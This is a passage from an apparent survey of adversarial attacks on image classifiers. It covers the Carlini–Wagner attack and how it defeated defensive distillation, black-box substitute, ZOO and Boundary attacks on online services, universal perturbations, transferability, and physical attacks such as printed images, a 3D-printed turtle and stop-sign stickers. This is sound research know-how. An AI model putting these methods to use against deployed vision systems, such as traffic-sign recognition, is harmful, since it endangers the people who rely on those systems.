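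A small repair made JSMA work again. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, divided the logits by T before applying softmax, which returned the gradients to a normal size. They also changed JSMA's scoring rule slightly and let it choose one pixel at a time. The repaired attack succeeded 96.4% of the time on distilled digit networks, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels, though they had tuned it for the distilled one.

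The same division did not make FGSM work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that TGSM, a simple attack, could also get past defensive distillation, so a powerful new attack was not necessary to defeat it.

### An objective based on logits

Carlini and Wagner nevertheless built a new attack, which they intended as a general test for defences. It is a targeted attack in the smallest-change form, and like L-BFGS it replaces the condition on the label with a penalty:

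minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

Here c multiplies the penalty f, so a small c favours a small change. The penalty compares the target's logit with the highest of the others:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the target is the third class, the penalty is 2 − 0 = 2. It falls as the target catches up and reaches zero when the two logits are equal. The constant κ sets how confident the network should be in the wrong answer. With κ = 0 the penalty stops falling at zero, so the attack gains nothing by making the network more confident. With κ = 5 the penalty keeps falling until the target leads by 5.

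They chose this penalty after comparing seven on 1,000 attacks, each with 20 rounds of search for c. These are the results for five of the penalties on digits, with a target class chosen at random.

| Penalty | Success | Average L2 change, successes only |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target | 100% | 4.35 |
| Target's probability behind the highest other | 44% | 3.22 |
| Target's probability below 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
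| Target's logit behind the highest other | 100% | 3.47 |
| Smoothed version of the logit penalty | 100% | 3.53 |

Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven penalties. Among those that always worked, it needed the largest changes, about a quarter larger than those the logit penalty needed. But the two penalties based directly on probabilities failed about half the time. Their average changes look small partly because the averages leave out the pictures on which they failed.

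The proposed explanation for the poor results is that no single value of c suits the whole search. As a picture moves towards an adversarial example, the target's logit rises roughly in a straight line, but its probability stays near zero for most of the way and then rises sharply. The average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰, or one millionth, near the original picture and about one half at the closest adversarial example. The attacker needs a c of around a million to start changing the picture, but this value later becomes far too large, and the search then raises the target's probability without keeping the change small. A logit changes at a steadier rate, so the same c works throughout.

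This explanation fits the probability penalties better than cross-entropy. Cross-entropy takes the logarithm of the target's probability, which cancels much of the flattening near the original picture, and that may be why attacks using it never failed. Cross-entropy still differs from the logit penalty with κ = 0 because it keeps falling as confidence in the target rises, even after the label has changed, while the logit penalty stays at zero.

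### Keeping the result a real picture

Earlier iterative attacks kept pixel values between 0 and 1 by clipping them after every step. Carlini and Wagner wanted to use Adam, an optimiser that carries information from one step to the next, and clipping after each step interferes with it. If the clipping is done inside the penalty instead, small changes to a pixel that has passed the limit have no effect on the penalty, so the gradient cannot bring the pixel back.

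They solved this with a change of variables, writing each pixel as

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel stays between 0 and 1 and the optimiser can give w any value. A w of 0 gives mid-grey, 2 gives 0.98 and −2 gives 0.02. The method of keeping pixels in range turned out to matter less than the choice of penalty. With the logit penalty and a random target, the average change was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the penalty.

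The attack uses binary search, as the L-BFGS attack did, to find the smallest c that succeeds. On digits, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave larger changes. In 70% of cases, the change found by the search was within 5% of the smallest available from any c, and in 98% it was within 30%. Like PGD, the attack can also start from several random points near the original.

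Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so the attack has to end by rounding every pixel. Rounding hardly affects an FGSM picture with ε = 0.1, where each value moves by about 25 steps. But a smaller attack might raise a pixel from 100 to 100.4, and rounding cancels that change. If rounding restores the correct label, Carlini and Wagner adjust one pixel value at a time until the attack works again. This repair never failed in their tests, and they counted only attacks that still worked after rounding.

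### Fewer pixels or a lower maximum

The same method does not work directly for the other two distances. The number of changed pixels jumps from one whole number to the next and gives no gradient. For L0, Carlini and Wagner therefore run the L2 attack repeatedly on fewer and fewer pixels:

1. Run the L2 attack on all the pixels it may still change.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the gradient of the penalty there, to estimate how much it contributed.
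3. Restore the pixel that contributed least to its original value and forbid further changes to it.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last success.

JSMA works in the opposite direction, starting with no changed pixels and adding more.

The gradient of L∞ applies only to the pixel with the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, minimising L∞ directly reduces the first change but doesn't stop the second from growing. On the next step the second is larger, and the two can keep swapping places indefinitely. The L∞ attack instead penalises every change above a threshold τ, which starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and tries again.

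### How small the changes became

The table compares these attacks with the best earlier ones on ordinary networks. For the untargeted attacks on ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 target classes instead of trying every wrong one.

| Distance and goal | Pictures | New attack | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, random target | MNIST | 16 pixels | 45 (JSMA) |
| L2, any wrong class | MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 (DeepFool) |
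| L2, any wrong class | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 (DeepFool) |
| L2, any wrong class | ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 (DeepFool) |
| L∞, random target | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.19 (repeated FGSM) |
| L∞, random target | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.014 (repeated FGSM) |
| L∞, random target | ImageNet | 0.006 | 0.01 (repeated FGSM) |

DeepFool's changes were therefore much larger than necessary, by a factor of five on CIFAR-10. The gains in L∞ were much smaller. The paper says its attacks are "never worse" than earlier ones, but for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the new attack needed an L∞ change of 0.0092, compared with 0.0078 for repeated FGSM. The new L2 and L∞ attacks typically took 10 to 100 times as long as their predecessors, though none needed more than a few minutes per picture.

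JSMA had produced recognisable digits when it started from an all-black image. Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own attacks and none of the results looked like digits, so recognisable shapes were evidently not needed to get the target label.

On ImageNet, changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value was enough to make Inception v3 mislabel some photographs. Flipping that bit turns 100 into 101, a change nobody can see. Carlini and Wagner write that they could reach "any desired label" this way, but their averages suggest that this holds only for some pictures and targets. One step on the 0-to-255 scale is about 0.004 of the full range. That was the average L∞ change for their untargeted attack, while random targets needed 0.006 and the hardest targets 0.01. FGSM also averaged 0.004 without a target, but it reached a random target only 2% of the time.

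Distilled networks offered little resistance. Every attack on them succeeded, and these are the average changes for random targets, with T = 100.

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The attacks had no limit on the size of the change, so a 100% success rate means little by itself. The evidence against the defence is how small the changes were. Even the hardest target for each digit needed only 36 changed pixels on average, far below the limit of 112 in the original test. On CIFAR-10, distillation increased the L2 and L∞ changes by about four-fifths, but they were still very small.

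Carlini and Wagner trained digit networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA succeeded less often as the temperature rose, the same pattern that had made higher temperatures appear safer. But the distance that Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

Carlini and Wagner also beat defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial digits on an ordinary network, raised κ, the attack's confidence setting, so that the network was very confident in the wrong answers, and gave the digits to a distilled network. At κ = 40, practically all of them fooled the distilled network too. A κ of 20 had been enough for transfer between two ordinary networks, each trained on half the data.

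### Judging a defence by old attacks

JSMA and FGSM did fail in the distillation experiments, but only because they had lost the signal they used to find adversarial examples. It was a mistake to conclude that such examples had become rare or far from the original images.

In their short paper on distillation, Carlini and Wagner advise anyone proposing a defence to find out why existing attacks fail on it and whether an attacker could adapt them. Dividing the logits by T is an obvious adaptation for someone who knows how the defence works. In their longer paper, they recommend testing a defence with a powerful direct attack and with a transfer test, which uses high-confidence examples made on an undefended network. The transfer test can expose a defence that only hides its gradients.

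Papernot and McDaniel, who invented defensive distillation, accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could now evade it. They attributed this to gradient masking, in which a defence destroys the gradients an attack needs without correcting the model's errors. They proposed a revised version that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. It resisted many digits altered by FGSM and JSMA with an L2 change below 4, but left an opening for an optimisation attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner. They tested it only on MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary.

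Researchers still use both of the smallest-change attacks. *QShield* (2026), which proposes a defence based on quantum circuits, describes the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack as a recommended primary test and DeepFool as a useful measure of the smallest change. Newer methods are meant to combine the accuracy of Carlini–Wagner with the speed of DeepFool. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) lists several, including SuperDeepFool, which finds much smaller perturbations than DeepFool while still requiring little computation.

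Even a well-known attack can give an unreliable test if its implementation is faulty. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each the same number of forward and backward passes through the network. They found significantly different results between implementations of the same attack, as well as five programming errors. Many implementations also return the last picture they tried, even when they found a closer adversarial example earlier in the search.

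## Attacking a classifier without seeing inside it

Most of the attacks described so far use the classifier's weights to compute gradients, but companies that sell image recognition over the internet usually keep those weights secret. In 2016 and 2017, researchers showed that an attacker can succeed without the weights, either by querying the classifier or by relying on transfer. These methods require very different amounts of effort.

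### Training a substitute

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) assumes an attacker who sees only the label the target gives each picture, and who doesn't know how the target is built or have its training data. The attacker trains a substitute model on pictures labeled by the target, then attacks the substitute with an ordinary white-box method.

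The Cagliari group had used a substitute against its PDF detector in 2013, but trained it on real files. Neural networks usually need far more examples, so Papernot and colleagues started with about 100 pictures and generated the rest. They first tried random noise, but the substitutes learned nothing useful from it, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit. They then used the substitute's own derivatives. For a picture x that the target has labelled y, the attacker makes a new picture:

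x_new = x + λ · sign(∂F(x)_y / ∂x)

Here F(x)_y is the substitute's probability for class y. The formula looks like FGSM, but the attacker uses it to choose the next question. It changes the picture in a direction in which the substitute's answer changes quickly, and the target's label for the new picture shows whether the substitute is right there. The full procedure is:

1. Collect a few pictures of each class, such as ten of each digit.
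2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train the substitute from scratch on all the labelled pictures.
4. Make one new picture from each existing one with the formula above, using λ = 0.1.
5. Return to step 2 with the new pictures, and stop after a set number of rounds.
6. Make adversarial images on the substitute and send them to the target.

The set of pictures doubles in each round. An attacker who starts with 100 pictures has made 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six. To save queries, Papernot and colleagues let the set double for three rounds and then extended only 400 randomly chosen pictures per round. Ten rounds then took 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. They also reversed the sign of λ every few rounds, which made the substitute agree with the target more often.

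Wiyatno and colleagues point out that only the substitute needs gradients, so the target can be a model without them, such as a decision tree. The tree was harder to copy, though. The best substitutes gave the same label as the target for 84% to 89% of test digits with most types of model, but only about 63% with the tree.

### Attacks on three online services

Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST training digits to MetaMind, Amazon and Google, which each trained a classifier and kept its details hidden. The researchers then used FGSM with ε = 0.3 on their own substitute models to alter all 10,000 test digits.

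| Service | Substitute | Queries | Altered digits misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | Neural network, started from 150 MNIST digits | 9,600 | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | Neural network, started from 100 digits drawn on a trackpad | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% |
| Amazon | Neural network | 800 | 87.44% |
| Amazon | Neural network | 6,400 | 96.78% |
| Google | Logistic regression | 800 | 88.94% |
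| Google | Neural network | 800 | 84.50% |
| Google | Neural network | 6,400 | 97.17% |

The only query count the paper gives for MetaMind is 6,400, which fits the trackpad digits. The 9,600 comes from doubling a set of 150 digits six times.

The substitutes did not have to be accurate. The two used against MetaMind labelled only 81.2% and 67.0% of ordinary test digits correctly. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was a logistic regression, which probably explains why a logistic regression substitute worked so well after 800 queries.

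The percentages in the table slightly overstate the effect of the attack, because they include digits that the services would have misread anyway, about 5% for MetaMind and 8% for the other two. The size of the change matters more. A digit network on the researchers' own machine misread 22.35% of the altered digits at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5. People can still read a digit at ε = 0.3, but they can also see that it has been altered. The services were real, but no one relied on these classifiers as products. The researchers had the services train them for the test, using the easiest of the standard datasets.

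The substitute also gets around defences that hide gradients. FGSM fails when applied directly to a network with defensive distillation, but Papernot and colleagues found that it worked through a substitute at every distillation temperature they tried. The substitute attack also did better than the direct one against a network trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15. At ε = 0.3, it fooled that network on 38.54% of digits, compared with 10.12% for the direct attack. Training on examples with ε = 0.3 instead reduced the success rates at that ε to 1.31% for the substitute attack and 0.91% for the direct one.

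### Estimating gradients from scores

If the target returns a probability for every class, the attacker can measure its gradients directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, raise one pixel value by a tiny amount h, query the target, lower the same value by h from its original level and query again. If f is the quantity the attacker wants to reduce and eᵢ changes only pixel value i, the slope is approximately

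(f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

With h = 0.0001, results of 2.00006 and 1.99994 give a slope of 0.00012/0.0002 = 0.6.

Chen and colleagues use the Carlini–Wagner objective for f. It requires logits, which the target doesn't return, so they substitute the logarithms of the probabilities. Softmax divides every class's exponentiated logit by the same sum, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. The substitution therefore works as well as the logits would, as long as the target returns probabilities to enough decimal places.

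The main difficulty is the number of queries. The Inception v3 classifier takes 268,203 pixel values, so estimating its gradient once would require 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. ZOO therefore picks 128 values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, adjusts those values and repeats the process with another 128.

Chen and colleagues compared ZOO with the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack and the substitute method. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, first at making the classifier choose any wrong class and then at making it choose a specific one.

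| Attack | MNIST, any | MNIST, chosen | CIFAR-10, any | CIFAR-10, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, white-box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ZOO | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Substitute with FGSM | 40.6% | 7.48% | 76.1% | 11.48% |
| Substitute with Carlini–Wagner | 33.3% | 26.74% | 25.3% | 5.3% |

ZOO's changes were also almost as small as the white-box attack's, with an average L2 distance of 1.50 compared with 1.48 for untargeted attacks on digits. The substitutes did much worse here than against the online services, even though Chen and colleagues gave them the same design as the target and used a larger ε of 0.4. An attacker evidently can't count on a success rate above 80%, and substitutes work poorly for getting an image classified as a chosen class.

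For ImageNet, ZOO searches for a perturbation of only 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to cover the photograph. In 1,500 rounds it used 384,000 queries to estimate 192,000 slopes per picture, and it fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 photographs. The average perturbation was about three times as large as the white-box attack's. Making the classifier output a chosen class took far more queries. Chen and colleagues deliberately picked a hard picture and an unlikely target, and needed 20,000 rounds, or 5.12 million queries, to get a photograph of a bagel classified as a "grand piano".

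### Following the boundary with labels alone

A service can prevent this by returning only the top label, which stays the same under almost every tiny change. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, found a way to attack with labels alone and without a substitute. Their Boundary Attack starts with a picture that already has the wrong label and gradually makes it resemble the original:

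1. Start from random noise that the target puts in another class. For a targeted attack, start from a photograph of the target class.
2. Take a random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original the same.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step straight towards the original.
4. If the label is still wrong after that, keep the new picture. Otherwise go back to the previous one.
5. Repeat until only vanishingly small steps towards the original still succeed.

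The attack adjusts its step size as it goes. Near a flat boundary, about half of random sideways steps should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the shape of the boundary, and the attack shortens them.

The Boundary Attack's final changes were about as small as those found with gradients. Converted to L2 distance, its median change was 1.7 on digits and 0.13 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.3 and 0.15 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Defensive distillation raised the Boundary Attack's medians only to about 1.8 and 0.20, since the attack doesn't use gradients.

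In a test on 20 photographs, the attack made an average of 1.2 million queries per photograph to fool ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for the same task. Most of the queries make an already small change smaller, so someone who only wants to escape notice can stop much earlier. One targeted attack started from a picture of a dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, the picture showed a cat with no visible trace of the dalmatian, but the classifier still labelled it a dalmatian.

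Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that identifies brand names and one that identifies celebrities. These were harder to fool than the ImageNet classifiers. A few pictures needed only tiny changes, but most needed changes of roughly 3% to 10% of the full range per pixel value, and the noise was slightly noticeable in some of them. The paper shows ten successful examples but gives no success rate.

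Training a substitute takes far fewer queries than ZOO or the Boundary Attack, and the attacker makes them only once, because the same substitute can produce any number of adversarial images. The other two methods start again with each image, but they don't depend on transfer. Later label-only attacks try to use fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024), for example, compares two directions of change without locating the boundary exactly along either. If a change of a given size fools the target in only one direction, the attacker keeps that direction.

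### One pattern for most pictures

An attacker who can't query the target at all may still succeed with a ready-made pattern. The group behind DeepFool showed this in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016). They looked for a single perturbation v that changes a network's label for most photographs, including ones the attacker has never seen. They built it up from 10,000 ImageNet training pictures:

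1. Start with v = 0.
2. Add v to the next picture. If the label changes, move on to another picture.
3. If it doesn't, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes this picture across a boundary, and add that change to v.
4. If v now exceeds the budget, project it back.
5. Go through the pictures again until v fools the desired share of them.

The patterns changed each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0-to-255 scale (an L∞ limit of 10) and were almost invisible in most photographs. The table shows the share of 50,000 validation images whose predicted label changed, on the network used to make the pattern and on five others.

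| Network the pattern was made on | Same network | Five other networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |

These figures count every changed label, even if the original label was wrong, so they aren't quite error rates. They still show that a pattern made on VGG-19 would change more than half the answers of an unknown network similar to the five tested. The highest rates were between closely related networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19.

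With an L2 budget of 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average picture, the universal pattern for CaffeNet fooled it on 85% of pictures, while random noise fooled it on 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain the difference by the shape of the classifier's decision boundaries. They computed the direction of the smallest adversarial change for many pictures and found that most of these directions lay close to a small set of shared ones, which allows a single pattern to work much better than noise. A random mixture of the 100 most important shared directions fooled CaffeNet on 38% of new pictures, so they account for part of the effect, and the algorithm finds a particularly damaging combination.

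Learning to ignore one pattern wouldn't protect a network, because there are many. Running the algorithm with the pictures in different orders produced patterns with little overlap. After the researchers trained VGG-F further on ten such patterns, a newly computed one still fooled it on 76.2% of pictures, and repeating the process brought no further improvement.

### Why adversarial images transfer

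An attack can transfer from one model to another when their gradients partly agree. In the linear digit classifier used earlier to explain FGSM, all the weights have the same size, and an attacker who knows them can shift the score by 9.8, compared with 0.35 for random noise. If the attacker has only a substitute model whose weights have the right sign for 60% of the pixels, then 60% of the changes help and 40% hurt. The resulting shift is 20% of 9.8, or about 2, which is still more than five times the shift from noise.

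Papernot and colleagues found in their digit experiments that the signs of the substitute's gradients matched the target's more often than expected by chance, mainly in the middle of the picture, where the strokes are. This agreement grew as they trained the substitute, and it was weaker for substitutes whose adversarial digits transferred less well.

Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, explain transfer primarily by the angle between two models' gradients. They attribute transfer that works better in one direction than the other to the size of the gradients, since the same change to a picture alters the output of a model with large gradients more. This might account for the unequal transfer rates that Szegedy and colleagues saw between their two multi-layer digit networks. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*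 (2018) reports that simpler, strongly regularized substitute models tend to produce images that transfer better.

It is less clear why separately trained networks should have similar gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues thought such networks learn roughly the same weights. That may hold for small datasets, but *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) cites a finding that different ImageNet models do not have similar weights, although adversarial images transfer between them.

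*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* offers an explanation of why attacks transfer between networks that doesn't require the networks to have similar weights. Photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the class even though a small perturbation can reverse them. Networks trained on different photographs of the same kinds of object will learn many of the same patterns, so an attack that reverses a pattern for one network reverses it for the others. To test this, the researchers trained several types of network on pictures in which only these fragile patterns predicted the label. Transferred attacks most often fooled the types that learned most from these pictures. This is better evidence than a similarity between gradients because it links transfer to the data, but it is still a correlation across a handful of network types.

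Shared patterns do not guarantee transfer. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) constructs a task on which a linear and a quadratic model are both vulnerable, but adversarial examples do not transfer between them. Transfer can also fail because the attack fits the source network too closely. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) describes perturbations that end on a sharp peak in the source model's loss that the target's loss doesn't have. Attacks aimed at a chosen class are the hardest to transfer, since both networks must make the same mistake. According to *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), an early large-scale study found that targeted examples did not transfer between different network designs.

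### Transfer under equal conditions

Researchers have since published more than a hundred attacks designed to transfer, often with comparisons that favour the new method. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, retested many of them under the same conditions. They made untargeted adversarial versions of 1,000 photographs on ResNet-50, with an L∞ budget of 16/255, and tested them on other classifiers. These are the error rates for six of the attacks. ViT is a vision transformer, and the last column is an adversarially trained classifier.

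| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| Repeated FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| Repeated FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

Repeated FGSM fooled the source network almost every time but transferred worse than a single step, which is consistent with it reaching a peak in the loss that only the source network has. Attacks that transfer better avoid such peaks. Momentum carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step, so that one unusual gradient can't throw the attack off course. VMI-FGSM also uses gradients from points around the current picture. MEF searches for a flat region, where the loss stays high even if the picture changes a little.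 OPS combines many transformations of the picture with random perturbations.

Some newer attacks did worse than older ones that their inventors hadn't compared them with. For instance, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM both did worse than VMI-FGSM. But attacks have improved overall, and in the same test the vision transformer's error rate rose from 7.5% with repeated FGSM to 90.6% with OPS, even though its design differs greatly from ResNet-50's. The test allowed changes twice as large as Mądry and colleagues did on CIFAR-10, and smaller changes would presumably transfer less often.

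The adversarially trained classifier was fooled much less often. Its error rate hardly varied among the weaker attacks, probably because most of the 40% consists of pictures that it gets wrong even without an attack. An attacker may do better by crafting the altered pictures on a model that was also adversarially trained. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that adversarially trained classifiers of different designs tend to be sensitive in the same parts of a picture, while ordinary classifiers share little of this sensitivity with them or with each other. Plain PGD transferred between adversarially trained classifiers about as well as OPS.

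Transfer attacks can also work on large models that accept both images and text. Wang and colleagues include large language models among the other targets of these attacks. Images made using public models can cause a closed model to describe the wrong object, but success varies widely between models, and forcing one exact answer is generally harder than causing some mistake. The ImageNet success rates don't apply to these models, which answer in free text rather than choosing from a fixed list of 1,000 classes.

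## Printed pictures, stickers and solid objects

In all the attacks described so far, the attacker passes an altered image file straight to the classifier. A car or a phone takes its own pictures, so an attacker can change only what is in front of the camera. The printer, lighting, viewing angle, distance and camera processing all affect the picture the classifier receives, and any of them might remove the perturbation.

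### Photographs of photographs

In a 2016 paper, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, printed them on an office printer, and photographed the pages with a handheld phone in normal indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the paper. Software then used QR codes in the corners of the page to straighten each photo and cut out the individual pictures.

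They measured the damage with a destruction rate, which is the share of pictures that the classifier labelled correctly after they were printed and photographed, counting only those that had fooled it as files. Each test started from 102 randomly chosen pictures.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Repeated, any wrong class | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
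| Repeated, least likely class | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

FGSM was the weaker attack on the digital files but the stronger one after the images were printed and photographed. At ε = 16, the classifier correctly labelled 1.0% of the files from the iterative attack towards the least likely class and 36.3% of those from FGSM. For the photographs, it correctly labelled 60.0% and 36.4%, respectively.

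FGSM moves almost every pixel value by the full ε, while the repeated attack makes a finer pattern and doesn't always use the whole budget. Blurring easily removes fine patterns. If an attack brightens one pixel by 8 and darkens its neighbour by 8, a camera that blurs the two together records no change, but it would still record a change if the attack brightened both by 8. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the repeated attack depends on exact combinations of pixel values that the camera can't reproduce.

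Two further results support this. When the test used only pictures that had fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence, the destruction rate at ε = 16 fell to 5.1% for FGSM but rose to 60.0% for the untargeted repeated attack. In software tests, changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the FGSM and untargeted repeated examples, while blur, noise or JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of those from repeated attacks.

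Photographing a page from straight in front is an easy test. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Their main target was YOLO, an object detector, which finds objects in a scene and draws a labelled box around each. For the repeated attack, the destruction rate rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres. They concluded that a car would misread such a sign only from a small range of distances.

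The evidence was thin because YOLO detected only 28% of the unaltered printed signs at 1.5 metres. Distance didn't always help the defender either, since FGSM signs made to fool a traffic sign classifier worked better from further away. But none of these attacks accounted for distance, and Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could build an example that works from most viewpoints.

### Averaging over many views

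Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, did so by including the changes of view in the optimisation. They call the method expectation over transformation (EOT). If r is a random transformation, such as a rotation followed by a change of lighting, and t is the target class, the attacker solves

maximise over x′ the average over r of [ log P(t | r(x′)) − λ · d(r(x′), r(x)) ]

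The first term rewards a high probability for the target class in the transformed picture. The second penalises visible change. Here d is a colour distance that roughly matches human perception, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

The logarithm favours examples that work from every view. Suppose one perturbation gives the target class probabilities of 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01 from three views, and another gives 0.6 from all three. The average logarithms are −3.07 and −0.51, so the attack selects the second.

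The attacker can't average over every possible view, so the algorithm samples them:

1. Draw a batch of random views.
2. Compute the picture that each view produces, and its gradient with respect to x′.
3. Average the gradients and take a step, keeping every value within the permitted range.
4. Draw new views and repeat.

For a solid object, x′ is the texture, the coloured surface wrapped around a fixed shape. For any one view, each pixel on the screen is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the gradient with respect to the texture is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views and reused up to 80% of them from one step to the next, because computing new ones was slow. For objects they meant to print, the views included any rotation, lighting from half to double the normal brightness, camera noise, and errors of up to 30% in each printed colour.

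"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested its method on Inception v3 with full knowledge of the classifier's weights. In simulation, the classifier gave 1,000 flat pictures the attacker's chosen wrong label in an average of 96.4% of random views. For 200 textures applied to solid objects, the average was 83.4%. The researchers then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times from various viewpoints.

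| Object | Chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, to pass for a rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, to pass for an espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. Many of its other wrong answers were close in meaning to the target label. For example, its most common label for the turtle after "rifle" was "revolver".

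Two objects are a small sample, and the experimenters chose the viewpoints by walking around them. Still, the turtle shows, at least for a classifier, that the sensitivity to viewpoint Lu and colleagues had asked about was a property of the earlier attacks and not of adversarial examples in general. However, fooling the classifier from a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation, and some of the changes were noticeable.

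### Stickers on stop signs

An attacker who wants to alter a road sign faces different limits from one who edits a file. A camera may not record a change of one or two steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The attacker can't alter the background and must use colours that a printer can produce. But the change can be plainly visible, as long as drivers still recognise the sign. Biggio and Roli had never thought that an attack needed to be invisible.

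Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put these limits into a single objective:

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + N + the average over photographs i of L(θ, xᵢ + rᵢ(M·δ), t)

M is a mask, equal to 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere. N penalises colours the printer can't reproduce. The average covers real photographs of the sign, taken from different distances and angles, and versions altered in software, and rᵢ turns and scales the stickers to match the sign in each photograph. Athalye and colleagues had simulated all their views, which Eykholt and colleagues thought could miss physical effects.

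To choose where the stickers would go, the researchers first let the attack change the whole sign but penalised the total change, which concentrated the perturbation on the most vulnerable areas. They then limited the stickers to those areas and shaped them like graffiti or abstract art, which people are used to seeing on signs.

They tested the signs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees, though they used the widest angles only at 5 feet. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a phone in a car and started filming about 250 feet from the sign. They drove towards it at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier read the stop sign as the chosen speed limit.

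| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | 15 positions | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti-style stickers | US signs | 66.7% | not tested |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Four of the graffiti's five failures were at close range, 5 feet. Even where the attack succeeded, the classifier's confidence was often low. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the classifier gave the sign with black and white stickers a 37% probability of being a speed limit sign and a 31% probability of being a stop sign.

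### A patch for any scene

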